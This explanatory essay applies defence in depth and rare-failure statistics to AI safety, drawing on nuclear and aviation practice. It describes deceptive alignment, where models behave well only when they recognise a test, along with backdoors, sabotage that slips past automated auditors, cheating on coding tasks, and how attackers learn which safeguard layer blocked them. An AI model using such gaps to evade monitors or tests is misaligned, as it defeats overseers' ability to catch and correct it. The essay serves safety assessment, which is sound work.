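Any protection can fail, even a proof, since its specification may leave something out. Engineers therefore combine several protections, so that an accident has to defeat all of them before it does serious harm. This approach is called defence in depth. The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes five levels for a power plant:

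1. Careful design and construction make faults rare.
2. Control systems detect abnormal operation and correct it.
3. Safety systems, such as emergency cooling, handle accidents within the design basis.
4. Further measures limit accidents that are worse than the design basis.
5. Emergency services protect people outside the plant if radioactive material escapes.

The single-failure criterion is a minimum requirement that no single fault may lead to catastrophe. Engineers often meet it through redundancy, which means installing extra copies of a protection, such as a second pump. Copies help when parts wear out at random, but a single cause can disable them all. This happened to the generators at Fukushima, and NEI Magazine concluded that the single-failure criterion had been inadequate there. Diversity means using protections that fail for different reasons. For example, a hilltop tank can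 still supply water by gravity when a power cut stops an electric pump.

The IAEA's advisers also warn that having several layers doesn't justify operating without one of them. OpenAI similarly went without a layer in 2026, when it tested its agents in sandboxes without the monitors that read their reasoning. Some failures, such as the sudden failure of a reactor's pressure vessel, can't have an independent backup. For these, engineers rely on better materials, regular inspections and larger safety margins.

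### What a layer is worth

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that everyone recommends layers for AI and "nobody says what a layer is worth". If three layers each fail once in 100 demands, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. But suppose a tenth of each layer's failures come from a shared cause that defeats all three. If p is the chance that one layer fails, β is the share of failures with a common cause, and n is the number of layers, then

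P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

With these numbers, the shared cause contributes 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, while independent failures contribute less than one in a million. The total is about one in a thousand, a thousand times worse than the first answer. A fourth layer with the same weakness would make almost no difference, but halving the share of common-cause failures would halve the risk.

Layers can also fail together without sharing a flaw, because some attackers are better than others. Suppose one attacker in 100 is an expert who gets past any given layer 90% of the time, while the rest get past it 0.1% of the time. Each layer stops about 99% of attacks on average. But an expert gets past all three layers 0.9³, or 73%, of the time, so about one attack in 137 succeeds. Multiplying the average failure rates would again give one in a million.

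A weak layer can add more protection than a strong one if the weak layer fails for different reasons than the existing layer and the strong one fails for the same reasons. If the existing layer misses one attack in 100, a second layer that misses exactly the same attacks adds nothing. An independent layer that misses one attack in ten reduces the share of attacks that get past both layers to one in 1,000.

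### How engineers keep nuclear weapons from going off by accident

Until the late 1950s, crews kept the nuclear material in American bombs separate from the rest of the weapon until shortly before use. Newer designs sealed it inside, so switches and sensors had to prevent an accidental detonation. On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell out. *One in a Million, Given the Accident* (Weaver, 2014) reports that one of them had four safety mechanisms, and the break-up and fall damaged or activated three. A single low-voltage switch prevented the detonation. Engineers knew that a shorted wire or human error had already turned on such a switch on other flights.

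The mechanisms had a common weakness. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) explains that dropping a bomb by accident creates essentially the same conditions as dropping it on purpose, so sensors designed to detect the conditions of a real attack could not distinguish between the two.

In 1968 Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, set limits on the chance of a nuclear detonation in bombs that had not received the signal to arm. The chance could be at most one in a billion over a bomb's lifetime in normal conditions, and at most one in a million in any accident. The second limit assumes that the accident has already happened, so nobody can meet it by arguing that aircraft rarely crash.

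Walske also required every weapon to be one-point safe. A nuclear weapon contains conventional explosive, which a crash or fire would probably set off from a single point. If that happens, the chance of a nuclear detonation must be less than one in a million. When a B-52 crashed near Palomares, Spain, in 1966, the conventional explosive in two bombs went off and scattered radioactive material, but there was no nuclear explosion.

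Engineers at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, realised that they couldn't confirm such small probabilities from the accident record. They also found that parts they had trusted behaved unpredictably after a fire. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. The engineers responded with three design principles:

- **Isolation:** barriers keep electricity, and any other energy that could start a detonation, away from the critical parts.
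- **Incompatibility:** the switch through the barrier opens only for a complex signal that an accident is extremely unlikely to imitate. The weapon doesn't contain this signal until the crew arms it, and a wrong signal locks the switch permanently.
- **Inoperability:** at least one critical part stops working for good before the barriers fail. For example, it may contain a material that melts at a much lower temperature than they do.

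Donnell calls the result "assured safety". It doesn't require the barriers to survive every fire, only that

time when the weapon becomes inoperable < time when isolation fails.

The design takes advantage of a common cause, because the heat that threatens the barriers also disables the weapon. Engineers can show this from the melting points of the materials without predicting exactly how a crash will unfold.

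Weaver adds independence as a fourth principle. Engineers can multiply the failure rates of separate safety subsystems to estimate the chance that all of them fail, but only if the subsystems fail for unrelated reasons. This is harder to ensure as a design becomes more complex. Reviewers need independence too. Sandia National Laboratories funds and manages the people who assess a weapon's safety separately from those who design it.

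James Cooper and colleagues at Sandia looked for ways to use these ideas elsewhere. Cooper reports that they found no new principles based on physical laws, but developed strategies that apply more widely. For an AI agent, sandboxes and permission limits provide isolation. An approval signed with a cryptographic key that the agent can't access would be an incompatible signal. Login credentials that expire every few minutes unless staff renew them would make an escaped agent partly inoperable.

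The strongest part of the nuclear argument applies least well to software, which has no melting point to guarantee which component will fail first. A fire also has no goal of arming the bomb, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face searched for administrator access.

### Anthropic's bumpers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes layers for catching a misaligned model. The name comes from the barriers that stop a beginner's bowling ball from rolling into the gutter. Anthropic doubts that researchers will understand alignment well enough in time to get it right by design, so it wants them to detect mistakes and try again:

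1. Developers train a model using existing methods.
2. During training they audit it in several ways, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour.
3. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier version and train it differently.
4. When the audits find no more warning signs, they release the model gradually and monitor it. A new warning sign sends them back to step 3.

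Anthropic expects no single audit to be reliable enough, but thinks about half a dozen "largely-independent lines of defense" would catch any potentially catastrophic misalignment in early human-level systems. Anthropic has some evidence for the individual layers. Tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 showed that the model was cheating on programming tasks, and changes to its training partly fixed this. In an auditing experiment, several independent methods revealed facts about a model's alignment that ordinary tests did not. However, *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes a later study in which audits caught models that sabotaged work openly, but automated auditors missed subtle sabotage unless people also read the transcripts.

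Anthropic also wrote in 2025 that thorough testing might have caught essentially every naturally misaligned model it had seen. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that hid its misalignment from every test would not have been counted.

Another problem, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that a developer who keeps training models until one passes the audits may end up with a misaligned one. Suppose one training run in five produces an aligned model, every aligned model passes the audits, and the audits catch 95% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 runs, 20 aligned models and 4 misaligned ones would pass, so a model that passes has a one-in-six chance of being misaligned. If only one run in 100 produces an aligned model, about five misaligned models pass for every aligned one. A developer who has failed many times should therefore be more suspicious of the model that finally passes.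 Learning from each failure could improve the odds, but changes that only hide the warning signs would make them worse.

Anthropic suggests testing the bumpers together by having a team with full knowledge of them build a deliberately misaligned model to get past them all. If the team succeeds, the bumpers need work, but if it fails, that is only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways. Anthropic expects the approach to become less reliable for systems that reason much better than people.

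### Training methods with the same weaknesses

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether seven alignment methods would fail under the same conditions. The table covers four of them. In human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the ones they prefer. In AI feedback, another model does the rating. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds the patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty, and changes them.

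| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI abilities become extreme or improve suddenly | May fail | May fail | May fail | Should hold |
| The model becomes deceptive early in training | May fail | May fail | Should hold | May fail |
| AI systems cooperate against people | Should hold | May fail | May fail | Should hold |
| Training on one bad habit makes a model behave badly in general | May fail | May fail | May fail | Should hold |
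| Checking work is no easier than doing it | May fail | May fail | May fail | Should hold |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |

Human and AI feedback, both in common use, share five of the six weaknesses, so using them together is closer to redundancy than to diversity. Debate and representation engineering share only one, which makes them a more promising pair, although nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model.

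Dung and Mai call their judgements exploratory, and a shared weakness doesn't show how often two methods would fail together. The table is still useful for deciding what to study. Dung and Mai recommend prioritising methods that fail for unusual reasons, even if they are less reliable individually.

### Five safeguards against extreme misuse

Developers also need layers of protection against people who want help with mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, divides current practice into five safeguards: filtering the training data, further training to make the model safer, monitoring its use, controlling access, and evaluating it before release.

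Filtering removes dangerous material before a model can learn it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that choosing training data carefully can build strong safeguards, but experiments are expensive, slow and prone to error. Recent work improved results by filtering small pieces of text instead of whole documents. However, *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse these methods, notes that later training or material supplied in a conversation can restore the missing information. A model with web access may also be able to find it.

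Further training teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which three kinds of safety training, even when combined, failed to remove a backdoor, a hidden rule that made the model misbehave when a certain trigger appeared. The same flaw thus survived three kinds of training that had looked like separate layers.

While people use the model, monitoring looks for dangerous conversations and access control limits who can use which abilities. Neither works on stolen weights, and a thief can also retrain the model to stop refusing. A single theft can therefore defeat three of the five safeguards, leaving filtering as the main obstacle.

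Evaluation before release shows how well other safeguards work, but it protects people only if developers act on the results. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under the same conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for less than $300. An attacker can choose the least protected model that has the necessary abilities, so adding layers to the best-protected one may not reduce the overall danger much.

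Evidence that these safeguards work in real use is still limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that they don't reliably prevent harm in every setting, and that developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

### When two monitors are better than one

Monitoring provides some of the best evidence on how layers interact. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic improved its classifiers, AI models that block conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version had one classifier for the user's request and another for the answer. Neither processed the whole conversation, and testers found attacks that both classified as harmless.

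The researchers replaced the pair with one classifier that read the request and answer together. Testers had found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the old system, and they found two in 226,000 against the new one. The new rate is about half the old one, but the difference could be due to luck, since the old rate would have produced only about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts. The new classifier cost about 50% more to run, but because it saw the full context, one layer did at least as well as the previous two.

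Anthropic's later system uses two checks again. A probe, which is a small calculation based on the model's internal activity, screens every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a separate classifier. This saves money, but the classifier never sees the attacks that the probe misses. Suppose each check independently misses 1% of attacks. If either could block a conversation alone, only 0.01% would get past both. If the classifier sees only what the probe sends it, an attack succeeds when either check misses it, which happens

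1 − 0.99² ≈ 2%

of the time. Two checks in this arrangement are worse than one, unless the probe misses very little. Anthropic therefore makes the probe highly sensitive. It sends on about 5.5% of conversations, roughly 110 for every one that the system finally blocks.

Cunningham and colleagues also measured how diverse the checks were. The probe and the classifier differed more often than two ordinary classifiers did about which conversations were most suspicious. Combining the probe with a classifier reduced successful attacks substantially, while combining two classifiers helped only modestly. The probe and the classifiers were trained on the same conversations, so the added benefit probably came from the probe's use of the model's internal activity instead of the text. But both could still miss a kind of danger that was absent from those conversations.

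In about 1,700 hours of testing, people made 198,000 attempts to break the final system and found one serious vulnerability. Nobody found one method that worked for all eight dangerous questions in the test. Paid testers hadn't found one for the previous version either, but experts outside that programme had, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The final system's results are encouraging, but they depend on who tested it.

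### Attackers who learn and staff who don't respond

Layers offer less protection if an attacker can find out which one blocked an attempt. Suppose each of three independent layers lets through one attempt in 100. An attacker who sees only the final refusal needs about a million attempts on average. If the attacker can tell which layer blocked each attempt, and can reuse whatever worked against the earlier layers, the average falls to about 300. Developers can give the same refusal for every layer and suspend accounts after repeated refusals, but an attacker may still learn something from how long a refusal takes.

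Layers can also depend on the same people. Gregoire points out in *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* that fences and alarms around a nuclear site aren't independent, because they only detect or delay intruders until somebody responds. If the guards don't come, all these layers can fail together. Several AI monitors that alert the same on-call team share this weakness. In June 2026, OpenAI's team received a valid warning and let the test continue. A second monitor sending the same warning might not have changed that decision.

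### Do layers create false confidence?

Critics of layered protection worry that it makes people careless, because each team may assume that another layer will catch its mistakes. A long list of safeguards can also look convincing even if they all have the same flaw. The history of nuclear weapons supports this concern. According to Weaver, the two main obstacles to making the weapons safer were overconfidence in existing designs and a fear that extra safety devices would make the weapons less reliable in war. Because no bomb had gone off by accident, people could argue that the existing precautions were working. In 1990, more than twenty years after engineers first recommended the new safety principles, only half the American stockpile incorporated them.

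Defenders of layers reply that no single method is good enough, so removing imperfect layers would usually make things worse. Dung and Mai accept this, but want developers to find out how strongly the layers' failures are related. For two layers, A and B, the exact formula is

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails given that A has failed).

Suppose layer A misses 10 of 1,000 attacks, and layer B misses 5 of those 10. Together they miss 5 in 1,000, so adding B halves the risk. Tested separately on all 1,000 attacks, B might miss only 10, which would suggest that it reduces the risk a hundredfold. Halving the risk may still be a good reason to add B, but a developer who claimed a hundredfold reduction would be wrong by a factor of 50.

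Ten attacks are too few for a good estimate. Testers can collect more by attacking layer A alone, then trying the successful attacks on layer B. They need to repeat the test when either layer changes, because retraining both on the same new examples could improve each one but make them more likely to miss the same attacks.

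## What testing can show about rare failures

Testers can estimate how often a system fails once they have seen it fail a few times. But a catastrophic failure should be so rare that no test produces one, so developers need to know how much they can conclude from seeing none.

### The rule of three

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants an AI system to check prescriptions, and the failure it fears most is approving a lethal dose. In a trial, the system checks n prescriptions and never makes this mistake. If it has the same probability p of making it each time, independently of the other checks, the chance of a clean record is

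(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the statistical rule of three, n checks without a failure put the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate at about 3/n. After 3,000 clean checks, the limit is one in 1,000. A claim of one in a million needs about three million clean checks. If a pharmacist spends a minute confirming each answer, that is 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the same claim would then need about 4.7 million checks. A claim of one failure in a billion hours needs three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years of operation.

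The 95% means that a system worse than the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of passing, not that the system has a 95% chance of being good enough. A developer who puts 100 bad systems through such a trial might see as many as five pass.

### Why extreme claims are out of reach

The figure of one in a billion per hour comes from civil aviation, which applies it to catastrophic failures of critical equipment. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

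NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to observe one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing a single copy would take 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

Programmers usually test a program, fix the bugs they find and test again. Butler and Finelli asked whether the trend in reliability across these rounds could replace the missing years of testing. They took data from six experimental programs, in which each successive bug was rarer than the last, and extended the trend to the point where the program would be reliable enough. Finding just the last bug before that point would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

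Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system, where nearly twelve times as much testing produced less than a fourfold increase in the average time between failures. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so the ones that remain cause failures only rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

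A fix can also introduce a new fault, so hours of failure-free running before the fix count fully as evidence of reliability only if the fix introduced none. This is a problem for AI developers because retraining a model can change billions of weights at once.

Redundancy doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the versions vote on each answer. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independently of the others, two will fail together about once in several billion hours. But if the versions share a weakness, two might fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers could test that system for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. When researchers ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs each, joint failures were far more common than independence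 would predict.

The one useful exception is a system that rarely receives input. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives only one input a day, and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for a one-in-a-billion failure drops to about 16 months. An AI system that makes a few important decisions a year might qualify, provided someone can quickly tell whether each answer is right.

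### What other evidence can add

Nobody certifies aircraft by testing alone. Engineers also examine the design, and what they learn changes how much a clean test is worth.

Littlewood and Strigini show this with Bayes' theorem, which combines earlier beliefs with new data. For someone who starts with no opinion about a system and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it survives another t hours is

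t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is only 50%, and the observer can be 95% confident only about the next 53 hours. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours, but wants to conclude that the system has an even chance of running a million hours without failure, must already be almost that confident before the test begins.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe where such a belief could come from. If engineers have examined a system so thoroughly that they are 95% sure it contains no faults, then after n hours without failure they can reasonably expect about 10n more. The calculation is simple if any remaining fault would cause failures at a constant rate. The system can fail only if it has a fault, which has a 5% chance before testing, and a fault that causes frequent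 failures would probably have caused one during the test. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 is at most about 1.3%, whatever the failure rate, and the chance of one in the next 10,000 is at most about 3.6%.

Operators can build up evidence in stages. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 10,000 hours of testing support a first year in which a few copies run for 100,000 hours in total. If that year goes well, it supports a second year of wider use. They acknowledge that the first users bear more risk than later ones. That may be tolerable for a new aircraft, but it is a poor approach when even one occurrence of the harm is unacceptable, because the evidence is weakest at the start.

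The larger difficulty with AI is justifying the 95% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby think it infeasible to understand how a machine-learning system works internally well enough to do so. They would instead surround it with simpler, well-understood software, so that less has to be proved about the AI system itself.

A developer might point to its record instead. If n earlier products all turned out safe, and the developer had no opinion beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one is safe at

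(n + 1)/(n + 2).

If five models in a row have been safe, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 6/7 probability, or about 86%, that the sixth will be safe too. This estimate assumes that the sixth model resembles the first five, but developers generally build a new model to do things the earlier ones could not.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found their basic message still valid. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but after a billion simulated trials, the main worry is whether the simulator resembles the real world and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They also complained that people kept crediting them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. They had never set one, because the limit depends on the system and on how much somebody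 will pay to test it.

In the early 1990s, guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software had a failure rate below one in 10,000, so designers had to add separate protections. Supporting a claim of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is feasible. Strict permissions and isolation help AI developers in the same way, because testing then only has to support a much weaker claim about the model's reliability.

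### Inputs that somebody chooses

The rule of three assumes that test inputs and real inputs come from the same source. The pharmacy's limit applies to prescriptions like those in the trial, in the same proportions. If doctors begin prescribing a new drug, some kinds of prescription become more common, and the limit has to rise. When no input becomes more than k times as likely as it was in the trial, the new limit is

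k × 3/n.

After three million clean checks, a tenfold shift raises the limit on the failure rate from one in a million to one in 100,000, which the pharmacy might accept.

An attacker can cause a much larger shift. Suppose one strangely worded prescription in a trillion makes the system approve anything. The trial would almost certainly not include it, and the one-in-a-million limit would still be correct for ordinary customers. But an attacker who discovers the wording can submit it every time, which makes k a trillion. The formula then gives a limit of a million, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

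More random testing barely helps, because even a trial a thousand times larger would have only about a 0.3% chance of including the fatal wording. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives this kind of shift as a main reason to care about failures that never occur in training.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI system could break the statistics without any help from an attacker, by behaving well only when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises a fraction r of its tests and always behaves well in those. In the rest, and in real use, it fails with probability p. The testers see failures at a rate of only (1 − r)p, so a clean record of n trials gives

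p ≤ 3/((1 − r)n).

If the system recognises 99% of its tests, three million trials without a failure support an upper limit on the failure rate of one in 10,000 instead of one in a million, and they support no limit if it recognises every test. To correct for this, testers would need to know what share of the tests the system recognises, but a system that hides its behaviour might also hide what it has recognised.

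Wu and Hilton discuss a case of this called deceptive alignment, in which a model looks for clues about whether it is in training or in real use, and behaves well only in training. Test scores alone would not reveal it. For example, a developer's new model could get the same scores as the old one on tests of good behaviour, but show more signs of detecting when it is being tested.

Although the two models scored the same, the new model's score is weaker evidence of how it behaves outside tests, because it is better at spotting them. It may still behave just as well when it doesn't recognise a test. To find out, researchers would have to compare its behaviour in tests that it recognises with its behaviour in tests that it doesn't, and the second kind get harder to make as models get better at spotting tests.

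Wu and Hilton suggest instead that researchers define a distribution of inputs broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to every situation the model might face in real use, including any clue that a test is over. Researchers would then estimate the probability of a catastrophe across that distribution. They would have to define catastrophe strictly enough that the model could not meet the definition by accident, or harmless flukes would dominate the estimate. They would also need a way to estimate probabilities far too small to measure by sampling.

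### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Ordinary sampling can't distinguish a failure rate of one in ten billion from one that is ten billion times smaller, because testers will see no failures in either case. Wu and Hilton compared two better methods for estimating such low rates.

Importance sampling makes failures more common on purpose and then corrects for it. If the pharmacy's system fails only on certain prescriptions that make up one in a million, testers could choose inputs so that these make up one in ten. Each is now 100,000 times too common, so each failure counts as only 1/100,000. A thousand trials would produce about 100 failures, and the estimate would be

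(100/1,000) × (1/100,000) = 1/1,000,000.

If an input x has probability P(x) in real use and Q(x) in the test, each failure on x counts as P(x)/Q(x). The correction is exact, but testers first have to find the inputs that cause failures, and if they find none, the estimate is zero.

The second method, activation extrapolation, doesn't need an example of the failure. Researchers record a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, on ordinary inputs. They then estimate how often those numbers would reach values that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton's main version splits each set of activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into more than four billion artificial ones. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts vary independently, which they may not.

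Wu and Hilton tested both methods on language models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by commercial standards. They used a harmless event as the "failure": the model choosing a particular word or word fragment as the most likely continuation of a random text. They first measured the true probabilities by running each model about four billion times on each of eight kinds of random text. They then selected outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each method only 65,536 runs to estimate those probabilities.

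Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But the scoring system could not handle estimates of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's results to fit the true probabilities, which a developer who needed the estimate would not have.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a scoring system that accepts zeros. Without the adjustment, importance sampling looked much worse, because it often found no failures among the rarest outputs. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate.

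Parulekar and Liu's method divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-million event might consist of six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the step before. The program starts with many sets of activations, keeps those closest to causing the failure, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. It then multiplies the six chances together to get the estimate. Its estimates were usually closer to the truth on average than those of the older methods, but they varied more, and some were far too low.

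The best method therefore depends on which mistake is worse. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, the older method that overestimated scored better. Someone guarding against catastrophe would probably prefer it too, although an estimate that is always too high can rule out safe systems.

Even the "true" probabilities in these experiments are rough. Four billion runs produce only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion output, so its measured probability could easily be wrong by half. Both experiments also used texts whose words were chosen independently, unlike anything a person would write. They counted a single word as the failure, whereas a catastrophe would involve a long series of actions. Parulekar and Liu say that their method doesn't certify safety.

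A language model may give different answers to the same question, so a question that it refuses 9,999 times might still get a harmful answer once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate how often this happens. The method alters the model's activations to produce an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then reweights that version's answers, as in importance sampling, to estimate how often the original would give harmful ones. This takes far fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly, but it measures the risk of one question at a time, and someone still has to think of each question.

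### Forecasting from the worst test results

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how a model would respond to questions it had not yet been asked. They started with each question's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a particular bad behaviour. These probabilities show how close each question came to getting a harmful answer, which the test results alone do not show when every answer is harmless.

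The worst question among 1,000 is usually worse than the worst among 100, and Jones and colleagues found that the increase follows a pattern. If p is the elicitation probability of the worst question, then ln(1/p) shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. In this invented example, the first two rows are test results and the others are forecasts:

| Number of questions | ln(1/p) | Elicitation probability of the worst question |
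|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | about 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | about 1 in 50 |

In practice, the researchers fit the pattern to the ten worst questions in the test. They can also forecast the chance that at least one answer is harmful when people ask each question once, which is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The chance of getting at least one harmful answer can be high even if each question is unlikely to produce one. If each of 10,000 questions has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

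To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the requests instead of the worst ten, gave predictions that were too low 72% of the time.

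A tenfold error is respectable when forecasting something nobody has observed. But the average error was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been much further off. The researchers also simplified most of these tests by measuring the probability of one specific harmful answer, although many other wordings would be just as dangerous. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key term, the forecasts were still fairly accurate.

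Jones and colleagues also got good results when forecasting misaligned behaviour. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions giving a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was, for example, to gain power or avoid being shut down. The forecasts again beat the simpler method on individual questions. As they accept, a model's choice between two options may be weak evidence of what it would do as an agent with a computer.

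The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many questions as the test. Popular models answer billions a day, so a developer who tests a model on 1,000 would have to extend the pattern at least a millionfold. The method also assumes that future questions come from the same source as the test questions, and that attackers don't learn from their failures.

This forecasting method works for weaknesses that show up faintly before they show up fully. A sudden failure would defeat it, even without an attacker. If a model has a backdoor that only one secret phrase can open, ordinary questions may give no hint of it, and a forecast based on the ten worst questions would then wrongly indicate that the model is safe. Jones and colleagues suggest using the method to monitor models after release, where developers could watch the worst elicitation probability rise and step in before it gets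 too high. That seems better than a single forecast before release, because new data would keep correcting the forecast.

### What red-teaming can establish

Red-teamers, who have permission to attack a system, search for failures as an attacker would instead of waiting for them to turn up. If a developer claims that nobody can get its model to explain how to make a nerve agent, one success refutes the claim, however many attempts it took.

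A failed search is harder to interpret. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a serious flaw exists, and the red team would find it 80% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to

(0.5 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%.

Suppose a system has a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw, and a testing team would find that flaw only 10% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance falls only to 47%, so the exercise has shown almost nothing. A more capable team that found nothing would also report no serious flaws, so the developer can't tell from the report how much the result means. The developer can roughly estimate a team's ability by planting flaws and counting how many it finds, but the estimate applies only to flaws like the planted ones.

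The number of attempts is a poor substitute for this information. Anthropic's testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on its layered classifiers, but that doesn't make the chance of a successful attack one in 198,000, because the attempts were not a random sample of what attackers will do. Many were probably variations on the same few ideas. The rule of three therefore doesn't apply, and an attacker with a new idea might succeed on the first try.

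Jones and colleagues point out that a search for failures can mislead by finding ones too rare to matter in ordinary use, or by missing common ones because it covers the wrong places or ends too soon. Finding very rare failures is less of a worry when the threat is an attacker, who can repeat them at will. Missing failures is worse, since a team that tries only clever wording will miss an attack through a file or a tool.

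When a testing team finds attacks that beat a model, developers often train the model on those attacks, but Wu and Hilton note that protection against one method of searching for attacks generally carries over only weakly to others. If the same team attacks again with the same methods and fails, it has mostly confirmed that the training worked on those methods.

Some flaws may be impossible to find by searching. Wu and Hilton use the example of a program that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, yet it is easy to calculate how likely a random input is to produce it. Red-teaming could miss a well-hidden trigger in a model for the same reason. Activation extrapolation might still estimate how likely a failure is, because it doesn't need an example of one. Importance sampling did better in their experiments, but Wu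 and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation, mainly because it could give developers new ways to make rare failures less likely. Importance sampling essentially leads to the existing method of training a model on the attacks that succeed against it.

A red team's result is most informative when it is published with an account of what the team's members could do, what access they had, how long they tried and which kinds of attack they left out. OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its own training environment, which was a good test by this standard because the attackers were about as capable as the systems the barriers had to hold. The same models will be a weaker test of barriers meant for their successors. Two weeks of attacks through a chat window can support a claim about amateurs with the same access, but not about a foreign intelligence service that has stolen the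 weights and can practise on its own copy for a year.

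## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Some risk remains even with limits, barriers, proofs and tests in place, and somebody has to decide whether to run the system anyway. AI companies are new to this decision, but aircraft makers and nuclear regulators have made it for decades.

### How much risk other industries accept

Aircraft designers rank possible failures by their worst effect and allow the worst ones least often. American and European guidance sets roughly the limits below. The last column gives the number of objectives that DO-178C, the industry's software standard, sets for software that could cause each effect.

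| Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable frequency per flight hour | Software objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the aircraft, with many deaths | 1 in a billion | 71 |
| Serious injuries or a few deaths | 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| Discomfort or minor injuries, and much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| Slight inconvenience | 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
| None | No limit | 0 |

Nobody can test software for billions of hours, so aviation regulators ask for more rigorous development instead. For the most critical software, someone other than the developer has to check 30 of the 71 objectives. This has worked well. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) reports that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify that a system met its safety requirements. The failures that did occur came from requirements that left out a danger.

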